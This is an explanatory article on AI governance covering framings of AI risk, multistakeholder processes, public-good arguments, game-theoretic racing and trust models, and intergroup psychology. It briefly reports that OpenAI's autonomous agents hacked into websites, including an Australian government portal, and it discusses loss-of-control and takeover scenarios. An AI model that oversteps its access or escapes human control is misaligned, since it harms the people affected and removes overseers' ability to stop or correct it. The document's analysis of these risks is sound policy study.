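# Trust, cooperation and "us versus them" framing in AI governance

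## What does it mean to call AI risk a shared problem?

AI governance is the mix of laws, international agreements, company policies and informal understandings that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the argument in the field comes from disagreement about what kind of problem AI risk is. Some people treat the dangers of advanced AI as a problem that companies, governments, researchers and the public share, and they look for joint rules, pooled information and institutions that include all of these groups. Others see a contest between sides with opposed interests, and they look for ways to win it or to restrain an opponent, such as export controls, protest, or regulation that companies would never have chosen.

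In November 2026, governments described AI risk both as a shared problem and as a threat from rivals. On 9 November the signatories of the French-led *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) affirmed their "shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is safe. On 20 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he praised an agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. He could hold both views because he was talking about different risks.

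### The parties and the lines between them

A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision about AI or is affected by one. Nearly everyone qualifies, but stakeholders differ greatly in what they know and can do.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US, hold most of the knowledge about those models. *Ninguém freia sozinho* ("nobody brakes alone"), a 2026 column in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, observes that only the laboratories know what their models can do, and only in part. Governments can make binding law, but they depend on the companies for information. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian daily Delo, notes that no US federal law obliges developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. It puts the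 yearly budget of the main American testing body at 15 million dollars and that of its British counterpart at almost 90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers released one. The Chinese government has wide powers over its technology companies but spreads oversight across several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

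Researchers work inside the companies, in universities and in independent institutes, and rarely form a single camp. Campaigners range from small expert groups to street movements such as PauseAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI's US founder spoke at a "Stop the AI Race" protest. The public uses the products, does the jobs that AI may change and lives near the data centres. It acts mostly through elections. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that voters from both American parties showed their opposition to unchecked data-centre growth in the midterms.

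The debate keeps returning to three divisions among these groups. The first is between companies, which compete with one another. According to the Exame column, a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers, talent and capital to one that does not, even if its executives sincerely believe in the danger. The 2026 calls for pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of frontier development, therefore asked companies to act together.

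The United States and China compete as well. Bessent told an American audience on 10 November that the two countries should guard against shared risks, but that their interests would not always coincide, as Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) relates. Ten days later Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi and gave no details of them. (American officials now often say "super intelligence" where others say AI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026); in US government usage it covers AI in general and not only systems that surpass humans.)

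The remaining division is between AI's critics and its builders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when companies signed the Paris Call, the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text was too weak. Critics are also sometimes divided over which harms deserve attention first.

In this debate, cooperation means keeping to an agreed level of safety while expecting rivals to do the same. The parties can still compete. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that the rule on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Adversarial framing describes an issue as a contest between an in-group and an opponent, so that one side's gain looks like the other's loss. This description is sometimes accurate, and an observer has to look at the interests involved to find out whether it is.

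### Who sits at the table

People who regard AI risk as shared often call for a multi-stakeholder process, in which companies, civil society and experts help make rules or give advice, with or without governments. A multilateral process involves only governments. The two terms sound alike, and politicians sometimes confuse them.

*Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) gives the fullest definition of multistakeholder governance. It must involve at least two of four classes of actor, which are states, formal intergovernmental organisations, firms, and civil society. Eleven combinations are therefore possible. The participants must also regard the issue as public, and procedural rules must divide authority among them so that no single actor is in command. A diplomatic deal between states does not qualify, nor does an association of firms in one industry, because each includes only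 one class of actor, however many members it has.

The model owes much of its standing to the internet. ITU (2013), the UN's telecommunications agency, records that a UN summit in 2005 adopted a working definition of internet governance in which governments, the private sector and civil society develop shared rules "in their respective roles". The arrangement suited a network that nobody owned. The Internet Society's *Internet Governance* (2025) describes tens of thousands of interconnected networks that no single actor manages or controls. Frontier AI is different because a few companies own the leading systems and can refuse access to them.

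Two agreements from November 2026 show the difference between multilateral cooperation, which involves only states, and cooperation that also includes companies and researchers. In the San Francisco Declaration, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries promised to protect sensitive AI technology and infrastructure. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) lists only states among the declaration's signatories. The Paris meeting a week earlier drew about 50 participants, including heads of government, leaders of AI laboratories and researchers, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Seven companies took part. The developers agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French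 communiqué set no timetable or sanctions.

Paris therefore passes the test of mixed attendance, but it is much less clear that it passes the test of divided authority, because the published accounts don't show that the researchers in the room had a vote or a veto. An invitation may recognise a person's stake without giving that person any power to protect it. Raymond and DeNardis found the same weakness in their own field, internet governance, which often failed to live up to its multi-stakeholder rhetoric, and they warned that actors can use the concept to conceal or advance their own agendas.

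### Shared harm and shared interest

People who call a risk shared often mean both that it would harm everyone and that everyone has the same interests in preventing it. The first can be true without the second. Everyone in a valley may fear the same flood, but the town downstream may still want the water diverted onto the farmers' fields.

Harm would spread most widely from a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists warned that this could bring "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", according to Futurism. The National notes that the AI developer Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of powerful systems escaping human control in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for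 coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026.

Nobody in this debate wants such an outcome, so their interests overlap a great deal, but they disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. A developer that takes a risk keeps the profit if it succeeds, while others bear most of the damage if it fails. People also disagree about the odds. In interviews with AI safety researchers, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found that takeover by an uncontrolled system was the most common disaster scenario, but that some respondents rejected its assumptions. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* even argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, a vastly capable system whose aims differ from ours. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will give up less to avoid it, even if it would kill them along with everyone else.

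Smaller AI failures do not harm everyone. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how, if such agents reached sensitive infrastructure, Washington or Beijing would convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack. In such a case, a company in one country may be responsible for harm to another. Both governments still benefit from a hotline, because neither wants to start a war by mistake.

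Job losses seem harder to describe as a shared problem. If an insurer replaces half of its claims staff with an AI system, the owners save on wages and customers may pay lower premiums, but the dismissed staff lose their income and perhaps the value of their training. Even if the total gains exceed the losses, the transaction itself gives the dismissed staff no share of them. It would be odd to say that the insurer and its staff share an interest in preventing the change, since the insurer is paying for it. They may share a narrower interest in an orderly transition, with notice, retraining or compensation, but they would have to bargain over who pays. Employment law and unions exist to handle such disagreements, which better testing of the model would not resolve.

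Concentration of power can benefit some people while harming others. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens more closely, for example, gains control that they lose. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* grants that technical means alone cannot address mass surveillance or the strengthening of authoritarian governments. Making an AI system reliably obey its operator solves one version of the control problem, but it also makes the system more useful to an operator who wants to dominate others. Reducing the risk of losing control of AI, which is the risk people share most, could therefore worsen the risk of concentrated power, on which their interests are most opposed.

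The rivalry between states is partly like this. According to the Exame column, China's minister of state security has accused certain countries of using a technological lead to stifle innovation elsewhere. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. Beijing can see measures that Washington takes for security as containment. Even so, two rivals that each fear domination may both prefer a settlement in which neither can dominate, provided that each can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

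### AI safety as a global public good

The most developed argument for treating AI risk as shared borrows the economic concept of a public good. Such a good is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from benefiting. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, contrasts public goods with goods that lack one or both properties. An oil reserve is rivalrous and excludable; ocean fish stocks are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep people from fishing them; a satellite network can serve many users but can exclude some. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease have both properties on a world scale, so they are global public goods.

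Scientists applied the idea to AI at a meeting in Venice in September 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, attended along with governance scholars from China and the West, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants asked states to prepare for emergencies, adopt a framework for safety assurance and support independent research on verification. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared the meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked scientists of East and West to confront nuclear weapons "as human beings" and not as members of this or that nation.

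The concept of a shared problem expresses solidarity, but it also predicts a failure to cooperate. Nobody can withhold the benefit of a safety measure from those who did not pay for it, so each party has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. Suppose a safety measure costs each of five developers 10, and each developer that adopts it brings a benefit of 4 to all five. If all adopt it, each spends 10 and receives 20. But a developer looking only at its own accounts would spend 10 to get 4 back, so it would do better to save the money and still receive 16 from the other four. If all reason this way, nobody adopts the measure. The developers therefore need some way to bind one another, even though they face the same harm and prefer the same outcome.

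How hard that is depends on how individual efforts add up, and Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns:

- In an aggregate effort, the total counts, as when many countries together phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer. Common standards for assessing AI systems could work like this, and a developer that moved to a country with laxer rules would weaken them.
- Under a weakest-link pattern, everyone is only as safe as the least careful participant. If one badly run laboratory could release an uncontrollable system, the caution of all the others would not suffice, and the careful would have a selfish reason to help or police the careless.
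- With a single best shot, one success serves everybody. A reliable method of proving that a system is safe would need inventing only once, though its inventor would still have to share it.

The benefits of a safe world, like those of clean air, are available to everyone, but the analogy is imperfect because the tools for producing safety can be secret or scarce. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which work that makes a system easier to understand or more reliable can also make it more powerful, so a government may refuse to share it with a rival. Monitoring tools, test protocols and procedures for responding to incidents are easier to separate from capability, which makes them more promising for rivals to exchange.

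The same paper raises two political objections to the concept. Calling safety everyone's responsibility may dilute the accountability of the few companies and states that create most of the danger. It may also impose equal duties on unequal parties. Safety rules written elsewhere could slow poorer countries' development, as some of them feared emissions limits would slow their industrialisation. Climate negotiators answered that fear with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share an obligation but do not carry it equally. AI governance seems to need a similar principle if "shared" is to mean more than that everyone must bear burdens that a few have caused.

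### "Safety for whom?"

Another objection concerns the word "safety". At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake images, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) takes her to be asking, "safety for whom?" Talk of existential risk is about all of humanity, and Wang argues that this can hide people whom AI systems already harm while working as intended. For example, a hiring algorithm that discriminates against women does harm even when it is fully under human control.

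The definition of AI safety has legal consequences. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination as a safety failure, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Researchers have not settled on a definition either. Harding (2025) examines the simple view that AI safety means preventing any harm from AI systems, and finds it in tension with how the field tends to describe its goal, which is in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems.

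How people define AI risk affects which work gets priority and funding. Lazar and Nelson (*AI safety on whose terms?*, 2023) pointed out that major companies were reportedly investing in the young field of AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Kasirzadeh (*From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, 2025) adds that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's brittle systems, and may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations.

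None of this refutes the claim that a loss of control could harm everyone. When the risk is human extinction, the answer to "safety for whom?" is everybody. The objection is stronger when someone goes on, as often happens, to speak for humanity as though it were a single party with one list of priorities. Wang himself thinks the vagueness of the word "safety" is useful because it lets groups with different concerns work together without first agreeing on a definition. The same vagueness also lets them sign the same declaration while expecting different things from it.

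Because of these differences, it is better to ask which parts of AI risk are shared, and by whom, than whether AI risk as a whole is shared or a contest. The answers affect how companies, governments and the public should govern each part.

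## When can rivals cooperate, and how much trust do they need?

The five developers who each did better by leaving a safety measure to the others faced a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Some of these problems are much harder to solve than others. A company may prefer to cut corners even when it knows that its rivals will be careful, or it may be willing to take care but cut corners because it doubts that its rivals will do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, provides a way to distinguish these cases and work out how much trust cooperation requires.

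Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. Testing a system takes time and money that a company could spend on finishing sooner. If the first company to release a product gains the most, each has a reason to test a little less than its rivals. When they all do this, they finish in much the same order as before, but with riskier products. Drug companies also compete to release products first, but they don't usually cut back on safety to do it. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. They found these pressures weaker for AI companies, partly because customers and regulators can't easily tell how safe a system is.

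The argument holds only if finishing early is a real advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn more about the market before they enter it. Collective action problems among companies are also not always bad for the public. A price war, for example, hurts sellers but helps their customers. Cutting safety, however, also harms people outside the industry.

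### The trust threshold

Suppose that two companies each decide whether to cooperate on safety or to defect, which means falling below the agreed level. Each company faces four possible payoffs:

- a, if both cooperate;
- b, if it cooperates and its rival defects;
- c, if it defects and its rival cooperates;
- d, if both defect.

Let p be the company's trust, meaning the probability that it assigns to its rival's cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice when its average payoff is higher:

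pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Moving the terms around gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). The left side is what the company gains by cooperating with a cooperative rival, multiplied by the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by cooperating with a defector, multiplied by the chance of that. If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, cooperation pays whenever p is above the trust threshold:

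p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Suppose each company gets a = 10 if both cooperate, b = 0 if only it cooperates, c = 8 if only its rival cooperates, and d = 4 if both defect by cutting corners. A company should then cooperate only if it thinks the chance of its rival cooperating is above 4 / (2 + 4), or two thirds. A company that puts that chance at 60% should defect, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. If a race in which both cut corners would go worse for them, so that d falls to 1, the threshold drops to one third, and the company should cooperate at the same 60% estimate.

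If d goes back to 4 and c rises to 12, trust no longer helps. The company does better by defecting whether its rival cooperates (12 against 10) or defects (4 against 0). The formula then gives a threshold of 2, which is impossible to meet because no probability can be higher than 1.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust itself, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs. Starting from the threshold of two thirds, a change of two points in any one payoff has the same effect:

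| Factor | Change | New threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | 2/3, as before | A rival shows how it tests its systems |
| Shared upside | a rises from 10 to 12 | 1/2 | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises from 0 to 2 | 1/2 | A careful company keeps its customers when a rival rushes |
| Low advantage | c falls from 8 to 6 | 1/2 | Fines take away part of the gain from rushing |
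| Shared downside | d falls from 4 to 2 | 1/2 | An accident in a race would damage both companies |

A single policy can change several payoffs at once. Liability for accidents, for example, makes defection less profitable whether or not the rival defects. A close race has the opposite effect and raises c, because a small cut in safety may be enough to take the lead. Shared downside is awkward to rely on because it gives the companies a stronger reason to cooperate but also means that they, and perhaps everyone else, will suffer more if they fail to.

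Trust also depends on the payoffs. If a new law gives my rival a better reason to be careful, I should expect my rival to take more care. Once my rival knows I expect this, it has more reason to trust me. Distrust can build up in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, which can keep a mistake or misunderstanding from starting this process.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

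The game with c = 12 is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 4 each, when cooperating would have given them 10 each. The game with c = 8 is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best by doing what the others are expected to do. Hunting the stag together and chasing rabbits separately are therefore both Nash equilibria, which means that nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

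In a stag hunt, each side will cooperate if it is assured that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance makes no difference, and cooperation requires a change in the payoffs, such as a fine for defecting or a threat of retaliation.

Repetition can supply that threat. Suppose that two companies play the game with c = 12 repeatedly, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A company that defects first gains 2 once (12 instead of 10) and loses 6 in every later round (4 instead of 10). Defecting therefore leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above one in four. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make the prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, and they consider one-shot games too pessimistic a model of AI development, which would involve many interactions.

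The threat of retaliation can keep rivals cooperating, but it may not work if AI advances very rapidly. If one company could gain an overwhelming lead in a single step, its rivals might never get the chance to retaliate. People who expect AI to advance gradually therefore have more reason to rely on reciprocity than people who expect a sudden leap.

### Choosing how much risk to take

Safety is all or nothing in the two-company game. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let competitors choose any level of it. Their model of a race to build the first powerful AI works as follows:

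1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling. A high ceiling means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low one means that cutting corners does.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. At a level of 0.7, the winner has a 70% chance of a working system and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.
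5. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with no enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its safety level alone. They do so for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. With a ceiling of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

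| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Surprisingly, information can also raise it. A team that knows nothing about its position expects only a small average gain from cutting safety, and it would run the extra risk even in races it would have won anyway. Once teams know everyone's capability, the leader can see how close the runner-up is. The leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster.

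Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win in a larger field. With a ceiling of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Knowing nothing about capability is still safest, but knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and skill counts for little. For two teams with a ceiling of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.2, the risk is 35% with full information and 72% when each team knows only its own capability.

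In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the task was or which approach would work. This is harder to believe of companies that compare their models on public tests. The findings about enmity and close rivals are probably more useful today, although the exact percentages depend on the assumption of a race with one winner and no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, adopting common aims or merging.

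### When the winner may lose everything

Many people who call AI development an arms race assume that it is a prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes this. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compares three games between two players who each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the "suicide race", both players lose 10 if anyone builds. The "safety-or-suicide race" is a mixture, in which building has a 50% chance of destroying everything and otherwise leads to the ordinary arms race. One player's average payoffs are:

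| Game | Neither builds (a) | Only the rival builds (b) | Only this player builds (c) | Both build (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | −10 | +9 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −10 | −11 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −10 | −1 | −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, neither player should build, whatever the other does, because reaching the disaster first brings no benefit. The safety-or-suicide race is a stag hunt, in which each player should build if the other builds and refrain if the other refrains.

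A stag hunt can still require a lot of trust. The threshold in Grace's last game is 4 / (1 + 4), so a player should refrain from building only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. If the chance of disaster rises to 60%, the trust threshold falls to 50%, and if the chance of disaster rises to 80%, the threshold falls to 12.5%. When the chance of disaster is below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and when it is above 90%, nobody should build. Grace made up the payoffs for illustration, so these figures don't measure the actual danger of AI. She argues that people cannot know which game they are in until they have estimated the risk.

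A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, puts the point where the game changes much lower. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%. An agreement is then possible in principle, but with the post's payoffs, the trust threshold just above 10% is almost 100%. It falls to 44% when the chance of disaster is 20%.

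*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, whom it quotes at length. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligent AI and "firing" it are the same action. He adds that a rival that succeeded in secret would win outright, with no possibility of retaliation. The post replies that a stag hunt never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing is. This is correct, but the trust threshold does rise as losing gets worse. In the example with a 20% chance of disaster, it rises from 44% to 62% if defeat is three times as bad as victory is good. Ash's worry is a reason to demand better assurance, even if it doesn't rule out cooperation.

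Another objection, from a reader in the comments, is that leaders might value victory far more than the post assumes, for example because they hope advanced AI will save them from ageing and death. The more they value victory, the greater the chance of disaster has to be before restraint makes sense.

Racing may be a mistake even when the rival will not stop. In another of Grace's models, one side's safety research also helps the other side, but only half as much. She assumes that the opponent puts everything into speed and that an AI without adequate safety work has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under these assumptions, the best response is to put everything into safety, because making the opponent's likely victory safer is worth more than a better chance of winning. That benefit disappears if the opponent cannot or will not use the research.

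In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether they contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that the cities are hurrying does not prove that hurrying is in their interest. Her point matters because developers often justify their speed by pointing to the speed of others.

### How costly signals build trust

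In a stag hunt, the players need to convince each other of their good intentions. Promises alone are weak evidence because a player that plans to cheat can make them too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

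Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out Kydd's model in detail in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. The model has two kinds of player, benign and hostile. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival. These payoffs are reversed for a hostile player. Both kinds lose 1 if a rival exploits them and get 0 if both players defect. Each player knows its own kind but not the other's, and trust here means the probability that the other player is benign. The game has two rounds, so each player can learn from the other's first move.

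Suppose the other player has a one-in-three chance of being benign, and the stakes are the same in both rounds. If benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, a benign player's expected payoff over the two rounds is 2/3 if it cooperates in the first and 1/3 if it defects. A hostile player gets 2/3 on average by defecting immediately, but only 1/3 by posing as benign and defecting in the second round. First-round cooperation is therefore a reliable sign of good intentions.

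Cooperating in the first round signals good intentions only if the stake is the right size. Hostile players will fake cooperation to gain more later if the stake is very small, and benign players will not dare to cooperate if it is too large. If each player sees a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, the first round must be worth between two thirds and two times the value of the second. Kydd concluded that a suitable stake exists however little the players trust each other at first, although deeper distrust calls for a smaller one.

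Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As Kydd predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Cooperating in the first round was also a more reliable sign that a player was benign when the stakes in that round were higher. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and almost 85% when it was worth twice the second.

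However, the participants cooperated much less than the theory predicted, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. When trust started at one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The participants were students playing for a dollar, so the percentages may not carry over to heads of government. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that starting trust doesn't matter. Kydd himself, in *International Relations Theory*, calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though he thinks it may be close enough in some contexts.

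Reciprocity can also make a rival's cooperation harder to interpret. According to *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that strictly rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives hostile rivals a strong reason to behave well. The state gets more cooperation in the short term but learns less about who would cooperate without the threat of punishment. This tradeoff may suit an AI company that mainly wants its rivals to test their next models properly. It is riskier if the company will later have to depend on those rivals when it cannot punish them.

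### Verification as a substitute for trust

Rivals need less trust if they can check each other's behaviour. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a = 10, b = 0, c = 12 and d = 4, no amount of trust was enough. Suppose that inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the honest company to abandon the agreement as well. The cheat then gets 4 instead of 12 half the time, so its average payoff falls to 8. The honest company gets 4 instead of 0 half the time, so its average payoff rises to 2. The game is now a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one half. If inspectors catch 75% of cheats, the threshold falls to one fifth.

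Verification therefore reduces both the temptation to cheat and the damage that cheating does to an honest party, but only if it works in time. If a company could finish and launch a decisive system before anyone noticed, verification would not change the payoffs. So Ash's point about secret development matters more for designing inspections than for choosing between game types. The parties also have to trust the inspectors and their methods.

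Inspections could create a different problem if they revealed how close the race was, since Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can increase risk. Askell and colleagues argue that companies build trust by being open about their intentions and actions. Both claims can hold, because a company can learn that its rival has completed an agreed set of tests without learning how well the rival's next model performs. Separating the two kinds of information may be difficult, though, since safety tests often measure what a system can do.

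### Unclear commitments and different estimates of risk

A company that tests a model for six months when its rivals expected nine has neither fully cooperated nor fully defected. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out such cases. Unless an agreement clearly defines a breach, a rival may see what the company considers a reasonable shortcut as betrayal and retaliate, which may lead to an escalation neither of them wanted.

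A company may also defect without meaning to. It might spend too little on safety because it has failed to foresee the consequences, while believing that it has kept its word. Threats do little to prevent a breach the company does not know it is committing. Better tests and shared information about accidents would help more. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit. They consider this a useful worst case but an implausible description, and warn that it can be self-fulfilling if companies come to expect nothing better of each other.

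Disagreement about the size of the risk is harder to deal with because it can leave rivals playing different games. Suppose two companies accept Grace's payoffs, but one puts the chance of disaster at 30% and the other at 60%. The optimistic company sees a prisoner's dilemma and builds. The pessimistic one would hold back if it were more than 50% sure its rival would too, but it knows the rival will build. By its own estimate it loses 10 on average if it refrains and 7 if it builds, so it builds as well, even though it thinks disaster is more likely than not. An inspection would only confirm what both companies already know, since neither has lied or misjudged the other's intentions. Trust could lead the optimistic company to hold back only if its estimate of the risk rose above 45%.

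## How does an "us versus them" framing change people's choices?

People respond to how a game is named and described, even though in theory the trust threshold depends only on the payoffs. An adversarial framing could lead them to value beating the other side for its own sake, which changes their payoffs, or to expect the other side to be hostile, which lowers their trust. Inspections and open communication can correct a mistaken expectation of hostility, but they do little to reduce the desire to beat the other side.

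### Groups with nothing at stake

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to find out how little it takes to make people favour their own group. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, he recruited 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 in Bristol, England, and tested them in groups of eight. The boys estimated numbers of dots, and the researchers then split them into two groups, supposedly by their answers but actually at random. In a second experiment, the groups were supposedly based on whether the boys preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Each boy then divided small amounts of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give himself any.

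The boys chose from lists of paired amounts. At one end of one list, a member of the boy's own group got 7 points and a member of the other group got 1. At the other end, they got 19 and 25. A boy who wanted the most for his own group, or the most for everyone, should have picked 19 and 25. But when Tajfel and his colleagues analysed the choices in 1971, they found that the combined payout had no significant influence. The boys tried to earn more for their own group, but they tried hardest to get ahead of the other one, even when this cost their own group money. Tajfel's article for Scientific American, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, attributed this to the division into groups alone, without any need for a history of hostility.

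An official who thought about AI in this way would prefer a small American gain that left China behind to a large gain for both countries. But the boys may not simply have wanted to win. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues argued in 1993 that people favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return. Participants who were promised a fixed payment, whatever the others chose, showed no favouritism. The effect is also fairly modest on average. In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results from experiments on cooperation and found that people cooperated more with their own group by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference came mostly from generosity towards insiders and much less from hostility towards outsiders.

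### Rivals who need each other

In Muzafer Sherif's Robbers Cave study, two groups of boys competed for prizes. In the summer of 1954, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting Robbers Cave*, 22 boys of about eleven went to a camp in south-eastern Oklahoma and stayed in two cabins out of sight and hearing of each other. They did not know the camp was an experiment. The groups named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, and after about a week the staff brought them together for a tournament with prizes only for the winning side. The boys traded insults, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

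Sherif then tried to make peace. Shared meals and films did not help, and some meals turned into food fights. He had more success with "superordinate goals", which both groups wanted but neither could reach alone. For example, the boys had to find a fault in the camp's water supply and pull a truck that would not start. Hostility faded over several such tasks, and the two groups chose to go home on the same bus.

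This is somewhat encouraging for people who see AI risk as a shared problem, since losing control of AI would threaten both sides, as the water shortage did. But the truck would not move unless enough boys pulled, and everyone could see whether it was moving. AI developers can free-ride more easily, and they do not all agree that there is an emergency. Sherif had also ended the tournament before he set the joint tasks, whereas companies and governments would have to work together while still competing.

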